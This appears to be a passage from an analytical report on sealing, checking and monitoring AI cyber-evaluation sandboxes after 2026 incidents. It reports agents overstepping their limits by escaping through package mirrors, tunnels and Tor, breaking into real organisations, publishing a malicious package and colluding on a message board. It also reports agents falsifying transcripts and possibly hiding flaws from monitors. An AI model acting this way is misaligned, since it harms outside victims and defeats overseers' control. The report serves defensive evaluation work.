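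Every control then needs a single owner, and a different person to confirm that it works. A clause making the two firms jointly responsible for isolation would recreate the original problem, because each could assume that the other had done the work. Easily forgotten items, such as fictional names, package registries, model keys and spending limits, should have owners too. Raftari warns that controls that look acceptable when reviewed separately can together leave an agent a way to escape, so one person should also own the review of all the controls together.

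A right to inspect lets the developer, or someone it appoints, test the environment from inside and see the raw results. Without it, the developer has to rely on what the contractor says, as Anthropic did. The right must also cover subcontractors and cloud suppliers, or the developer won't be able to check the parts of the environment that the contractor doesn't know about.

Approval should lapse when the environment changes. The contractor would have to give notice of any new network rule, template, task or hosting supplier, and somebody would have to repeat the affected checks. Irregular varies the parameters of its simulations and works to short deadlines, so requiring a manager to sign off on each change would either delay the tests or become a formality. It would be more realistic to compare each new configuration with the approved one automatically. The developer should also give notice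 when it introduces a more capable model or removes a safeguard, because either change can make an acceptable environment unsafe.

Either firm should be able to stop a run without the other's consent. The contractor can shut down the machines. The developer can cut off the agent's access to the model, although programs the agent has already started may keep running. A contractor may hesitate if stopping means missing a deadline, so the agreement should protect it from penalties when it stops a run in good faith.

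The clause on logs has to specify who keeps them, for how long, who reviews them, and how often. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event. Irregular also wants firms to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts, which is sensible because an emergency is a bad time to negotiate over confidential data.

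A notification deadline should run from the first credible sign of a fault, not from the end of the investigation. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, but it did not notify Irregular until Monday 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Nobody has said whether Irregular was running other developers' tests in the same environment over that weekend. If Anthropic had been required to warn Irregular within a few hours, and Irregular had been permitted to warn its other customers, any such developers could have been warned before Monday. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice to organisations outside the vendor relationship.

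Liability is the least settled of these matters. Martin wrote in August that significant questions about it remained unanswered. A contract between the developer and the contractor can settle how they share the cost of an attack by an agent, but it cannot limit claims by the companies attacked, because they are not parties to it. Dividing the cost according to which firm was responsible for the failed control would give each firm a reason to check its controls. However, a small contractor might be unable to pay for serious damage, so it would need insurance or the developer's financial backing. Heavy penalties could also tempt a contractor to conceal a fault. Reducing its share of the cost when it reports a fault promptly would partly offset that temptation.

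### The developer's influence over the findings

All these rights give the developer more control over an organisation that is supposed to judge its model. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic already works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Anthropic supplies the model, so in practice it can veto the test.

A developer with a veto over an evaluator's tests could suppress important evidence. A cautious developer would refuse a test like AISI's in July, which gave agents open internet access. Yet according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the findings from that test were the main reason Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk. The test also put strangers at risk, so even an independent evaluator cannot be free to choose the network access for its tests. Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic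 has refused a test to avoid a bad result, but an outsider would find it hard to tell, because a developer could cite safety whatever its motive.

One answer is to give the developer authority over the boundary and the evaluator authority over what happens inside it. The developer could then insist on a sealed network and stop a run that breached it, while the evaluator chose the tasks, scored them and decided what to publish. The two roles would still overlap somewhat, because Anthropic requires explicit limits in the prompt, and its re-runs of Opus 4.7 showed that such limits can change the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure. Evaluators should publish the required wording with their results, and record each test the developer refused or stopped, along with the developer's reason.

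A third organisation could instead confirm that the evaluator's environment is sealed, so the developer would not need to enter it. This would take time and money and create another division of responsibility where a duty could be overlooked, but the inspector would have no stake in how the model performed.

Evaluators that depend on a developer for information sometimes still reach unfavourable verdicts. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* relied on non-public material from Anthropic to assess part of the February risk report, but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Evaluators also sometimes work unpaid, as METR did when it spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

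Developers can still influence smaller matters, such as the timing and wording of reports. Irregular timed its post-mortem to follow its customers' statements, and METR showed several AI companies the account of its own security incidents before publication and made minor wording changes. These are ordinary courtesies between organisations that share confidential information, but they let developers see criticism early and give them a chance to soften it.

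METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents goes further than most of these arrangements in protecting the investigator. Anthropic has given METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and access to employees, who may share confidential information. But both sides must agree to extend the investigation beyond the first eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, though METR would not have to rely on that intention if the agreement gave it the right to extend.

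## Checking that the environment is sealed before a run

A contract can name the person who must confirm that a sandbox is sealed, but that person still needs a way to check. An open connection can take much longer to find than to repair. Irregular's chief executive said in November that the firm had corrected its missing isolation controls the same day, EconoTimes reports, but the fault had taken about six months to find.

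The table below lists the steps an evaluator should take, in order. The steps come from Anthropic's rules for partners, Raftari's proposals and ordinary network practice.

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List every route out | Services that nobody had counted as part of the boundary | Routes that nobody on the team thought of |
| Block outbound traffic by default, from outside the agent's machines | Forgotten settings, and agents that change their own firewall | Permitted services that pass requests on |
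| Keep credentials outside | Working keys within the agent's reach | Keys hidden in task files or old notes |
| Compare the live configuration with the approved one | Missing settings and unrecorded changes | Mistakes in the approved version |
| Run isolation probes and a control probe | An open route, whatever caused it | Routes and moments that nobody tried |
| Check fictional names | Real domains and packages with the same name | Similar names and later registrations |
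| Confirm that the task is solvable | Broken targets and missing files | Tasks that are too hard for this model |
| Have the model attack the sandbox | Flaws in barriers that looked sound | Rare flaws, and any the model doesn't report |
| Repeat after every change | Faults that the change introduced | Changes that the operators don't know about |

Anthropic asks its partners for most of these steps. Under its August 2026 rules, partners should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model's API, the interface software uses to send requests to the model. Partners should verify this configuration before every evaluation, have the model probe the sandbox, and confirm that the challenge has a solution. The rules apply when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic says it also follows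 them internally.

The published rules don't cover fictional names, although a shared name led to the Opus 4.7 break-ins. They also don't specify how a partner should verify the configuration, so an engineer who only read the settings file could claim to have complied. Under Raftari's stricter version, evaluators would check connectivity, routes, credentials and external names before and during every run.

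### Routes, rules and keys

The list of routes should start from every machine where the agent's commands can take effect. These include its own container, the practice targets, the machines that run its tools, and any machine that later runs code the agent has written. An engineer records what each machine can contact directly and what it can reach through another service. Package mirrors, name-lookup servers and metrics services belong on the list, since agents have got out through each of them. For this purpose, *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government's cyber security website published in November 2026, recommends threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.

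A firewall that blocks egress by default drops all outbound traffic except to a short list of approved destinations. The main advantage is that people notice mistakes, because a download fails if someone forgets to approve its destination. With a firewall that allows traffic by default, nothing fails when someone forgets to block a destination, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

The firewall should run on equipment that the agent cannot control, because an agent with administrator rights on a machine can rewrite that machine's firewall rules. In Raftari's account of the July incident at OpenAI, agents gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that hosted a sandbox. Raftari predicts that an outbound rule enforced outside the research environment would survive more attacks than a proxy inside it, but nobody has run the experiment proposed to test this.

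Keys can stay outside the sandbox if the agent's requests pass through a separate program that adds the key on the way out. Engineers should also search the sandbox for keys that got in by accident, in task files, software images or notes from earlier runs. In one of Irregular's tests, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found in the exercise. Raftari suggests using a fake credential when a task needs one. A search can miss a real key in an unusual format, so it also helps to follow the Australian advice to use short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

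### Comparing configurations and calculating what is reachable

The approved configuration records what the developer and the evaluator agreed. Engineers should compare it with the settings the running machines are using, because the file meant to produce those settings may be out of date, or another file may have overridden it.

This comparison would have caught Irregular's fault only if the approved version had listed the isolation controls.

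Automated network reachability analysis checks more broadly whether any traffic could get from the machine to the internet. The software builds a mathematical model of the network from its routes, firewall rules and address translations, then follows every class of traffic through the model without sending any real traffic. The large cloud companies offer such tools for their own networks, and the open-source tool Batfish does the same analysis using the configuration files of routers and firewalls.

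Sending test traffic checks the sandbox directly, but it can test only a small fraction of possible connections. IPv4, the older of the two internet addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,536 numbered ports, which makes about 280 trillion combinations. Suppose a firewall blocks ordinary web traffic, but a leftover rule allows traffic on one unusual port. An engineer who tried to load a web page would fail and might conclude that the sandbox was sealed. Reachability analysis would find the leftover rule and the route it opened.

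The calculation is only as accurate as the model of the network. It leaves out any firewall whose settings nobody supplied, and it assumes that the equipment works as configured. It also usually follows traffic only as far as the machine that receives it. At OpenAI, an analysis could have correctly reported that a sandbox had no direct route to the internet but could reach the package mirror, which could reach the internet. The analysis could still have missed that the agents could make the mirror send requests for them, which is how they got out.

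Engineers can look for relays of this kind by comparing a list of the machines the sandbox can reach with a list of the machines that can reach the internet. Any machine on both lists could be a way out, but someone has to test it to find out whether its software would let an agent through.

### Probes that must fail and a control that must succeed

In an isolation probe, the operators deliberately try to reach something that should be unreachable. A good target is a server they own on the public internet, because its log will record traffic that arrives even if no reply gets back, and an agent can leak data over a one-way route. The operators should try to reach the server by name and by IP address, over both IPv4 and IPv6, through DNS, and through each permitted relay.

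A probe can also fail because the probing tool is broken or the outside server is down. The engineers should therefore run a control probe, using the same tool on the same machine to contact an approved destination, such as the package mirror. This control probe must succeed. They should also check that the outside server is running by contacting it from a computer with ordinary internet access.

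If the controls succeed and every isolation probe fails, the routes the engineers tried were closed at that moment. If a control fails, the result is invalid and the run has to wait. If any isolation probe succeeds, the environment is open, even if its configuration file specifies isolation.

Some setups open the network to install software and close it afterwards, so probes should run after installation, immediately before the agent starts. They should run in the environment the agent will use, from the practice targets as well as its container. Running them again with administrator rights shows what an agent could reach if it gained those rights.

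Checking a sample of environments is a poor substitute for checking them all. If two of 200 environments are open and an assessor probes 20 at random, the chance of missing both is about 81%. These checks are easy to automate, so the harness can probe the environment at the start of every run and refuse to start the agent if the result is wrong.

### An isolation fault in FDE-Bench

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to hacking, provides a small documented case. It uses 136 tasks to test whether agents can configure software so that it runs properly. The agent works in one sandbox, and a separate grader rebuilds what it submits and checks the result.

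When the researchers audited the isolation, they found that an early configuration had exposed the grader's Docker socket to processes on the agent's side. Programs send commands to Docker through this socket, so an agent that found it might have been able to interfere with its own grading. Trying to load a website from the sandbox would not have revealed the fault, because the socket is a local connection. The researchers replaced the configuration and now run live isolation probes against every release.

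Their network audit also found that the agent could reach PyPI, which the rules allowed, but not the code-hosting site GitHub, which they did not allow. Because the PyPI connection worked, the failed GitHub connection indicates that the filter was on, not that the network was down.

Ding and colleagues also test each task before release. A correct solution must succeed, and three deliberately inadequate ones, including a submission that changes nothing, must fail. A trial that crashes counts as an error, not a pass. Isolation probes need the same rule, because otherwise a crashed probe will be mistaken for evidence that the network is sealed.

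The researchers say their probes don't cover attacks by the agent on the operating-system kernel. The Docker service in the agent's sandbox runs with high privileges, and the design guards against accidental and opportunistic access. This protection may be acceptable for a test of configuration skills, but it would be too weak for a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

The grader also had looser network rules than the agent. It built submissions with unrestricted internet access, and a build file can contain commands, so commands written by an agent could have run on a connected machine after the agent had finished. A probe from inside the agent's sandbox would not find that route, so the list of routes has to include those through machines that later run the agent's code.

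### Names, tasks and prompts

Irregular's background check missed the real company's little-known domain. An automated check can catch such domains because the domain name system and public registration records list obscure domains as well as famous ones. An engineer can extract every web address, email domain and package name from the environment's files and look each one up automatically.

Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as ".test" and ".example", under which nobody can register a name. A fictional company's address with one of these endings cannot match a real domain, but the ending reveals that the company is fictional. A tester who wants a realistic name can register the domain and keep it for as long as the scenario is in use. Neither method stops an agent from moving on to a real site with a similar name, as one did in Irregular's test.

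Anthropic also wants partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. The most convincing evidence is a reference solution that works in the finished environment. Ding and colleagues require one for every task and rerun it before an evaluation, because the public software a task depends on can change. They found that one task's reference solution had stopped working after someone repackaged it and dropped a single setting.

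Engineers should run the reference solution after they have closed the network. Otherwise the solution might depend on a download that the agent can't make, and the test would give the agent a reason to look for a way online.

A solvable task may still be too hard for the model. In FDE-Bench, the reference solutions solved all 136 tasks, but ten went unsolved by all seven models in the main comparison. An agent therefore needs a permitted way to give up, and Raftari proposes commands that let the agent report that it is blocked, ask for review and end the run. The evaluator should try these commands before the test, since a faulty harness stopped an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from aborting its task. The Australian guidance similarly advises testing the operators' own emergency shutdown.

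In the prompt, Anthropic prefers "You should not access the internet" to "You do not have internet access." The instruction still applies if someone leaves the network open, but the claim that there is no access would then be false and mislead the agent.

Anthropic's re-runs indirectly support this preference, since Opus 4.7 responded more to firm instructions than to evidence that its target was real. But reminders soon lost their effect on Mythos 5, so a better prompt cannot make up for skipping the probes.

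An evaluator could add a sentence in case the setup is wrong, such as an instruction to stop and report if the agent reaches a system outside the list. Raftari suggests testing this response by telling an agent that it is offline while leaving a controlled decoy network within its reach. The agent should notice the contradiction, stop and tell someone.

### Having the model attack the sandbox

The checks described so far are mainly for finding open paths. Anthropic also asks partners to let the model under test look for flaws in the barriers themselves. The model first analyses the configuration without running anything, then tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise it closely.

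Anthropic wants this exercise run without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox, so the ordinary probes have to check the network first. Otherwise, a team that asks a model to break out could cause the incident it is trying to prevent.

OpenAI did this after strengthening its containment, using its strongest models and a great deal of computing power to attack the new boundaries. The agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI's engineers had designed these defences after the July escape, so an evaluator should not assume that careful design makes this step unnecessary.

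An environment may have a flaw even if test attacks fail to find one. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in one run out of 1,000. A test of 100 attempts would miss it about 90% of the time, but in an evaluation of 5,000 runs, the chance that at least one agent finds it is over 99%. Anthropic recommends extended testing because some evaluations involve thousands of runs.

The result also depends on the model reporting honestly, since it could conceal a flaw to keep it from being fixed. The supervisors can reduce this risk by reading the model's commands as well as its report, and by giving the same job to a different model. Raftari proposes using a separate agent for the attack, while Anthropic specifies using the model being tested. Using both would cost more, but the tested model has the abilities that the sandbox must withstand, and a separate model is less likely to conceal the same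 flaw.

### How much a check reduces the risk

The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has published a real fault rate. Suppose each setup has a 1% chance of a fault that opens it to the internet, and an evaluator builds 200 setups independently. The chance that all 200 are sealed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 87%.

A check that catches 95% of these faults would cut the chance that a setup is still open from 1% to 0.05%. The chance that at least one of the 200 environments is open would fall to about 10%, and a second check that caught 95% of the remaining faults would cut that to about 0.5%.

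That last figure holds only if the two checks miss different faults. Comparing configurations and analysing reachability both rely on recorded settings, so both could miss a connection that is absent from those records. If the second check misses exactly the faults that the first missed, the chance stays at about 10%. Raftari suggests multiplying the reliability of several layers only if their failures are roughly independent, and otherwise rating the whole system by its weakest layer. A live probe complements either check well because it can fail for different reasons.

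The 200 environments may not be independent either, because evaluators often build many environments from one template. The next table varies the number of templates, with the fault rate still at 1% and the number of environments still at 200.

| Independent templates | Copies of each | Chance that at least one environment is open | The same chance after a 95% check | Environments that one faulty template opens |
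|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 87% | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 1 | 200 | 1% | 0.05% | 200 |

Without a check, the average number of open environments is two in every row of the table. Using a single template makes it much less likely that any environment is open, but if the template is faulty, every run has a way out. Irregular attributed several customers' incidents to one scenario, which resembles the case in the bottom row.

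An engineer can examine one environment template far more thoroughly than 200 separate designs, and a single repair fixes every copy. But any fault the check misses is also in every copy. Individual copies can still go wrong, for example if one starts on a host with different network settings, so each copy needs its own quick probe even after a thorough review of the template.

A passed check also goes out of date when the environment changes. After Ding and colleagues changed the specifications of 29 tasks and a rule that affected another 35, they reran their release tests on all 64. They treat the results as evidence only for the version they tested. An evaluator can do the same by storing a digital fingerprint of the configuration with each result. If the current configuration no longer matches the fingerprint, the old result doesn't count.

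Some changes do not appear in the evaluator's files. A cloud supplier may change a default, a stranger may register a domain, or a developer may supply a more capable model. Network probes and name lookups should run before every test, even when the fingerprint matches. The model attack is slower and needs to run only when there is a new template, a new model or a change to the barrier.

### When a test needs the internet

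Isolation can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and that a test without it may do less to reduce the risk of misuse after release. In August, AI developers and security firms were reconsidering how to run such tests, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports an opposing view from cybersecurity experts, who think completely disconnected environments may be essential for the most capable models.

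Irregular's argument is most persuasive for tools and knowledge. A model that can download a public attack tool may succeed where it would otherwise fail, and a developer that saw only the failure would underestimate the danger. The argument is weaker for gathering information about the target, because the target is fictional. The real internet holds no true information about it, and any company an agent finds there is a different one. Irregular describes the open connection in the test with the name collision as unintentional, and does not claim that the test needed it.

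Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. If Irregular was right that internet access made its tests more realistic, some of its newer results may understate what a model could do for a real attacker, and its customers should allow for that.

An external evaluator will find it hard to disconnect the test environment completely, because the model usually runs on the developer's computers and its responses have to reach the test over some connection. To remove that connection, the evaluator would have to get a copy of the model, which creates a risk of theft, or let the developer host the whole test, which reduces the evaluator's independence.

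Most tests need only some of what the internet offers, and an evaluator can often supply it in a safer form.

| What the evaluator provides | What the test gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An internal copy of tools and packages, fixed before the run | Downloads that the testers foresaw | The agent may lack a tool that a real attacker would have |
| Saved copies of websites | Documentation and reports of known flaws | Pages may be missing or out of date |
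| A simulated internet with decoy sites | A chance to see how the agent treats strangers' systems | The agent may conclude that nothing is real |
| Filtered access to named sites, for downloads only | Current tools and information | Requests can carry data out, and the filter may let uploads through |
| Open access with live monitoring | Almost everything a real attacker has | The agent may do harm before anyone stops it |

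FDE-Bench filters its agents' internet access through a proxy that allows only software registries and logs every request. This is a sensible compromise for configuration tasks, but the approved list includes PyPI, where Mythos 5 published its malicious package. A hacking test would need a filter that also blocked uploads or, preferably, an internal copy of the registries with no live connection to the outside.

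AISI's July test, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, shows the risk of open access. OpenAI reports that in one of those runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service to make a server inside the test environment reachable from the internet. The server held material for attacking software on the test range. The attempt failed, but allowing outbound traffic had given outsiders a way in. A filter that allowed only the sites needed for tools would probably have blocked the tunnel.

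These organisations now treat open internet access as an exception or are reviewing when to allow it. Anthropic and the evaluator decide case by case whether a pre-release model may have it. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by then it had tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests.

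An evaluator that requests open access should specify which result a sealed test could not produce, and run the sealed version first. If the model completes the task offline with an internal copy of the usual tools, the developer knows it has the capability, and connecting it to the internet would add risk for little new information. If the model fails, the evaluator can find where it got stuck and supply the missing tool or document before considering a live connection.

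## Watching the run, searching the records and telling those affected

An evaluator that allows a live connection relies on somebody to stop the agent in time. A sealed test needs the same safeguard in case the seal fails. In the published cases, it took between 15 minutes and about seven months for anyone to notice that an agent had gone where it should not.

### What a live monitor should compare

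Anthropic now asks its partners to run a monitor throughout every cyber evaluation and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. The monitor, which can be a set of rules or another model, tracks the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity. If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Checking traffic against the scope statement is simplest in a sealed test. The statement lists the machines the agent may contact, so traffic to any other address is a violation, whatever the agent was trying to do. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, enforcing this rule would have stopped the agent at its first outside connection, before it had broken into anything. The rule works only if the monitor covers traffic from every machine in the test, including the practice targets.

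A test with internet access is harder to monitor. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, so a rule against outside traffic would have ended every run. The monitor has to check what the agent does online instead. Downloading a tool seldom requires opening an account, writing to a stranger, uploading a file or logging in to an unlisted system. Rules against those four actions would have caught much of what AISI's agents did, including creating fake identities and messaging a maintainer.

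The evaluator should record traffic on equipment outside the agent's reach and compare it with the transcript. If the log shows a connection that matches no command in the transcript, one of the records is incomplete or false. Greenblatt and two METR researchers studied transcripts at OpenAI and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The cases they noticed were obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

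A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its actions can also be misled. When Anthropic replayed its incidents through several monitors, those that read the model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth, and the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of those three. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but it developed them after it knew about the incidents, so they should at least catch these.

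### When to stop, and how many runs to stop

Anthropic's own live classifier checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking has to come first because agents work faster than people respond. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in at most about 34 hours, or at least about 55 an hour. If the monitor had only sent an alert and somebody had read it an hour later, the model could have taken another 55 actions.

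Automatic stops can also end runs unnecessarily. If a monitor wrongly objected to one harmless action in 10,000, it would end about 17% of 1,900-action runs by mistake, and staff with a release deadline would be tempted to make it less sensitive. An evaluator can limit this by reserving automatic stops for signs that need little judgement and pausing the run for the rest.

| Sign | Response | Case in which it would have helped |
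|---|---|---|
| Traffic to an address outside the scope statement | Block it, end the run and pause related runs | Anthropic's four incidents |
| An attempt to get through a barrier | Block it, end the run and pause related runs | OpenAI's July escape |
| The agent writes that its target may be real | Pause the run until a person has checked the target | Claude Opus 4.7, in all four runs |
| The agent tries to give up | End the run | The early Claude Opus 4.6 |
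| The automatic shutdown fails | Switch off the machines or cut off access to the model | OpenAI's name-lookup case |

A problem in one run is a reason to suspect others. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Ending only the run that prompted this response would not have been enough, because later agents were reusing accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

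OpenAI's incident spread even faster. The first message on the unsanctioned message board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, one of them was running code on Hugging Face's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. "Related runs" should therefore include every run that shares a template, network, credential or outside service with the faulty one.

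Anyone on duty should be able to stop related runs without asking the team that needs the results. Before the runs restart, someone outside that team should confirm that the route is closed. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, agents got back onto the internet a day later.

### How long detection took

| Case | Time before anyone recognised it | Time from then until the runs stopped | What brought it to light |
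|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's name-lookup case | Up to 15 minutes | About two and a half hours | Live monitoring |
| AISI's cyber range | Up to about three days | Up to an hour | General security monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | About nine days from the first code run on Hugging Face's servers | Many runs had already ended | OpenAI's inquiries, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion |
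| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about three months | The runs were long over | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months | The run was long over | Collecting transcripts for METR |

AISI's one-hour response time is counted from an alert on the morning of 28 July, but agents had been acting out of scope since 25 July. A timeline of the most serious run, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced from AISI's technical paper, covers 34.5 hours (Willison, 2026). Checking the transcript just once an hour would have given more than 30 chances to stop that run. Willison was also surprised that the agents had no network sandbox at all.

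AISI was also somewhat lucky. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions GitHub had placed on it. Without those restrictions, the alert might have come later or not at all. AISI acknowledges that it had no system built to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran an automated review on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A firm that reviews 10% of its transcripts and never misreads one has a 10% chance of finding an incident that occurred in a single run, as three of Anthropic's four did. For an incident with four runs, like the one involving Opus 4.7, the chance is about 34%.

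### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's July search was meant to cover every cyber evaluation in which Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an AI agent for the search. The agent missed a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found this batch, which contained the fourth incident, in August while preparing material for METR.

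Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Three things determine how many incidents a search like this finds: the share of relevant transcripts it covers, the share of real incidents that the first stage flags, and the share of those that the second stage recognises. The shares multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that coverage is 95% and each stage catches 90%:

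0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

The search would miss nearly a quarter of all incidents, even though each part of it seems good on its own. If there were ten incidents, it would have about a 7% chance of finding them all.

Raising both stages to 99% would bring the total to about 93%. But if the search covered only 60% of the relevant transcripts, the same two stages would find just 59% of the incidents. Anthropic missed its fourth incident in July because nobody had collected the transcript, so the much wider second search was a sensible correction.

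The second search found all four known incidents, but that is only weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. A search that caught half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. A stronger test would be to plant realistic fake incidents among the transcripts, without telling the people who run the search what they look like, and count how many the search finds.

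The search's coverage needs a separate check against an independent record. At OpenAI, Greenblatt and the METR researchers picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts OpenAI had given them for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An evaluator could similarly pick outside connections at random from its firewall log and check whether the search had included the runs that made them.

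False alarms limit how sensitive a search can be. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read. A firm that raises its threshold for flagging to save time will miss more real incidents, so it should publish the threshold with the result.

Evaluators also have to keep their records long enough to search them later. An evaluator that deleted its transcripts and network logs after 90 days would have had none left from the January run by August.

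### Notification and disclosure

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic started its review two days later. On Monday 27 July, three days after identifying its first three incidents, it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. When it published its account on 30 July, it had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations.

A week from first suspicion to public report is quick, but the victims waited three days longer than they had to to be told. Stolen credentials keep working until their owner changes them. A first notice needs only the facts the owner can act on, such as when the agent got in, which accounts it used and what it took, and the analysis of why the model did it can come later.

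Anthropic took longer to disclose the fourth incident. Its post of 31 August still mentioned only the three from July. The company disclosed the fourth on 9 September and said it had by then notified everyone affected.

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It told GitHub first, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. OpenAI went public a day after tracing the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

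Fast disclosure can make a report less accurate. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose promptly and that this limited its first analysis, which it later had to revise. This is a reason to put less in the first report rather than delay it. An early report can give dates, systems and known effects, list what is still unknown, and leave discussion of the model's beliefs and motives for later.

In a letter of 2 September, Representative Casar told Anthropic that nothing in its reply to earlier questions suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". He pointed out that the April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic had started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The public record supports Casar on detection. Anthropic had called its review proactive, which is true in the sense that no victim had complained, but Anthropic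 also says that OpenAI's incident prompted the review.

Casar also asked which dates, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. Another complaint was that nobody outside the company could test its claim about its public safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since described its replay tests and published the Mythos 5 transcript. In July it said it could not yet release the other transcripts without exposing the organisations affected. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but not from an investigator bound to secrecy.

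### The terms of outside investigations

Two outside inquiries followed the summer's incidents. Two METR researchers investigated at OpenAI with Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. METR is investigating the incidents at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, longer if both sides agree |
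| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Models | No access to the main model | Access planned, according to Anthropic in July |
| Result | Published on 26 August | Apparently unpublished in early December |

OpenAI initially invited the investigators for two days. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The investigators say the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. Their account would have been noticeably worse after only two days, so investigators need the right to return. At OpenAI, they could return only by invitation.

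They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They used free model access worth roughly $400,000. According to their published statement, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text.

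The inquiry's agreed scope is a bigger problem for an assessor than the redactions. It covered seven questions about what the agents did and why, but left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs, so the inquiry does not establish whether OpenAI's containment now works.

METR's inquiry at Anthropic has wider access, but METR has not published any findings from it. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. Either the two sides have extended the work or METR is still preparing its report. METR has published other assessments of Anthropic since then, which show how much the terms can vary.

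Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, but they saw only its internal risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how, in October, the company began giving METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the new arrangement gives six researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may publicly criticise the redactions.

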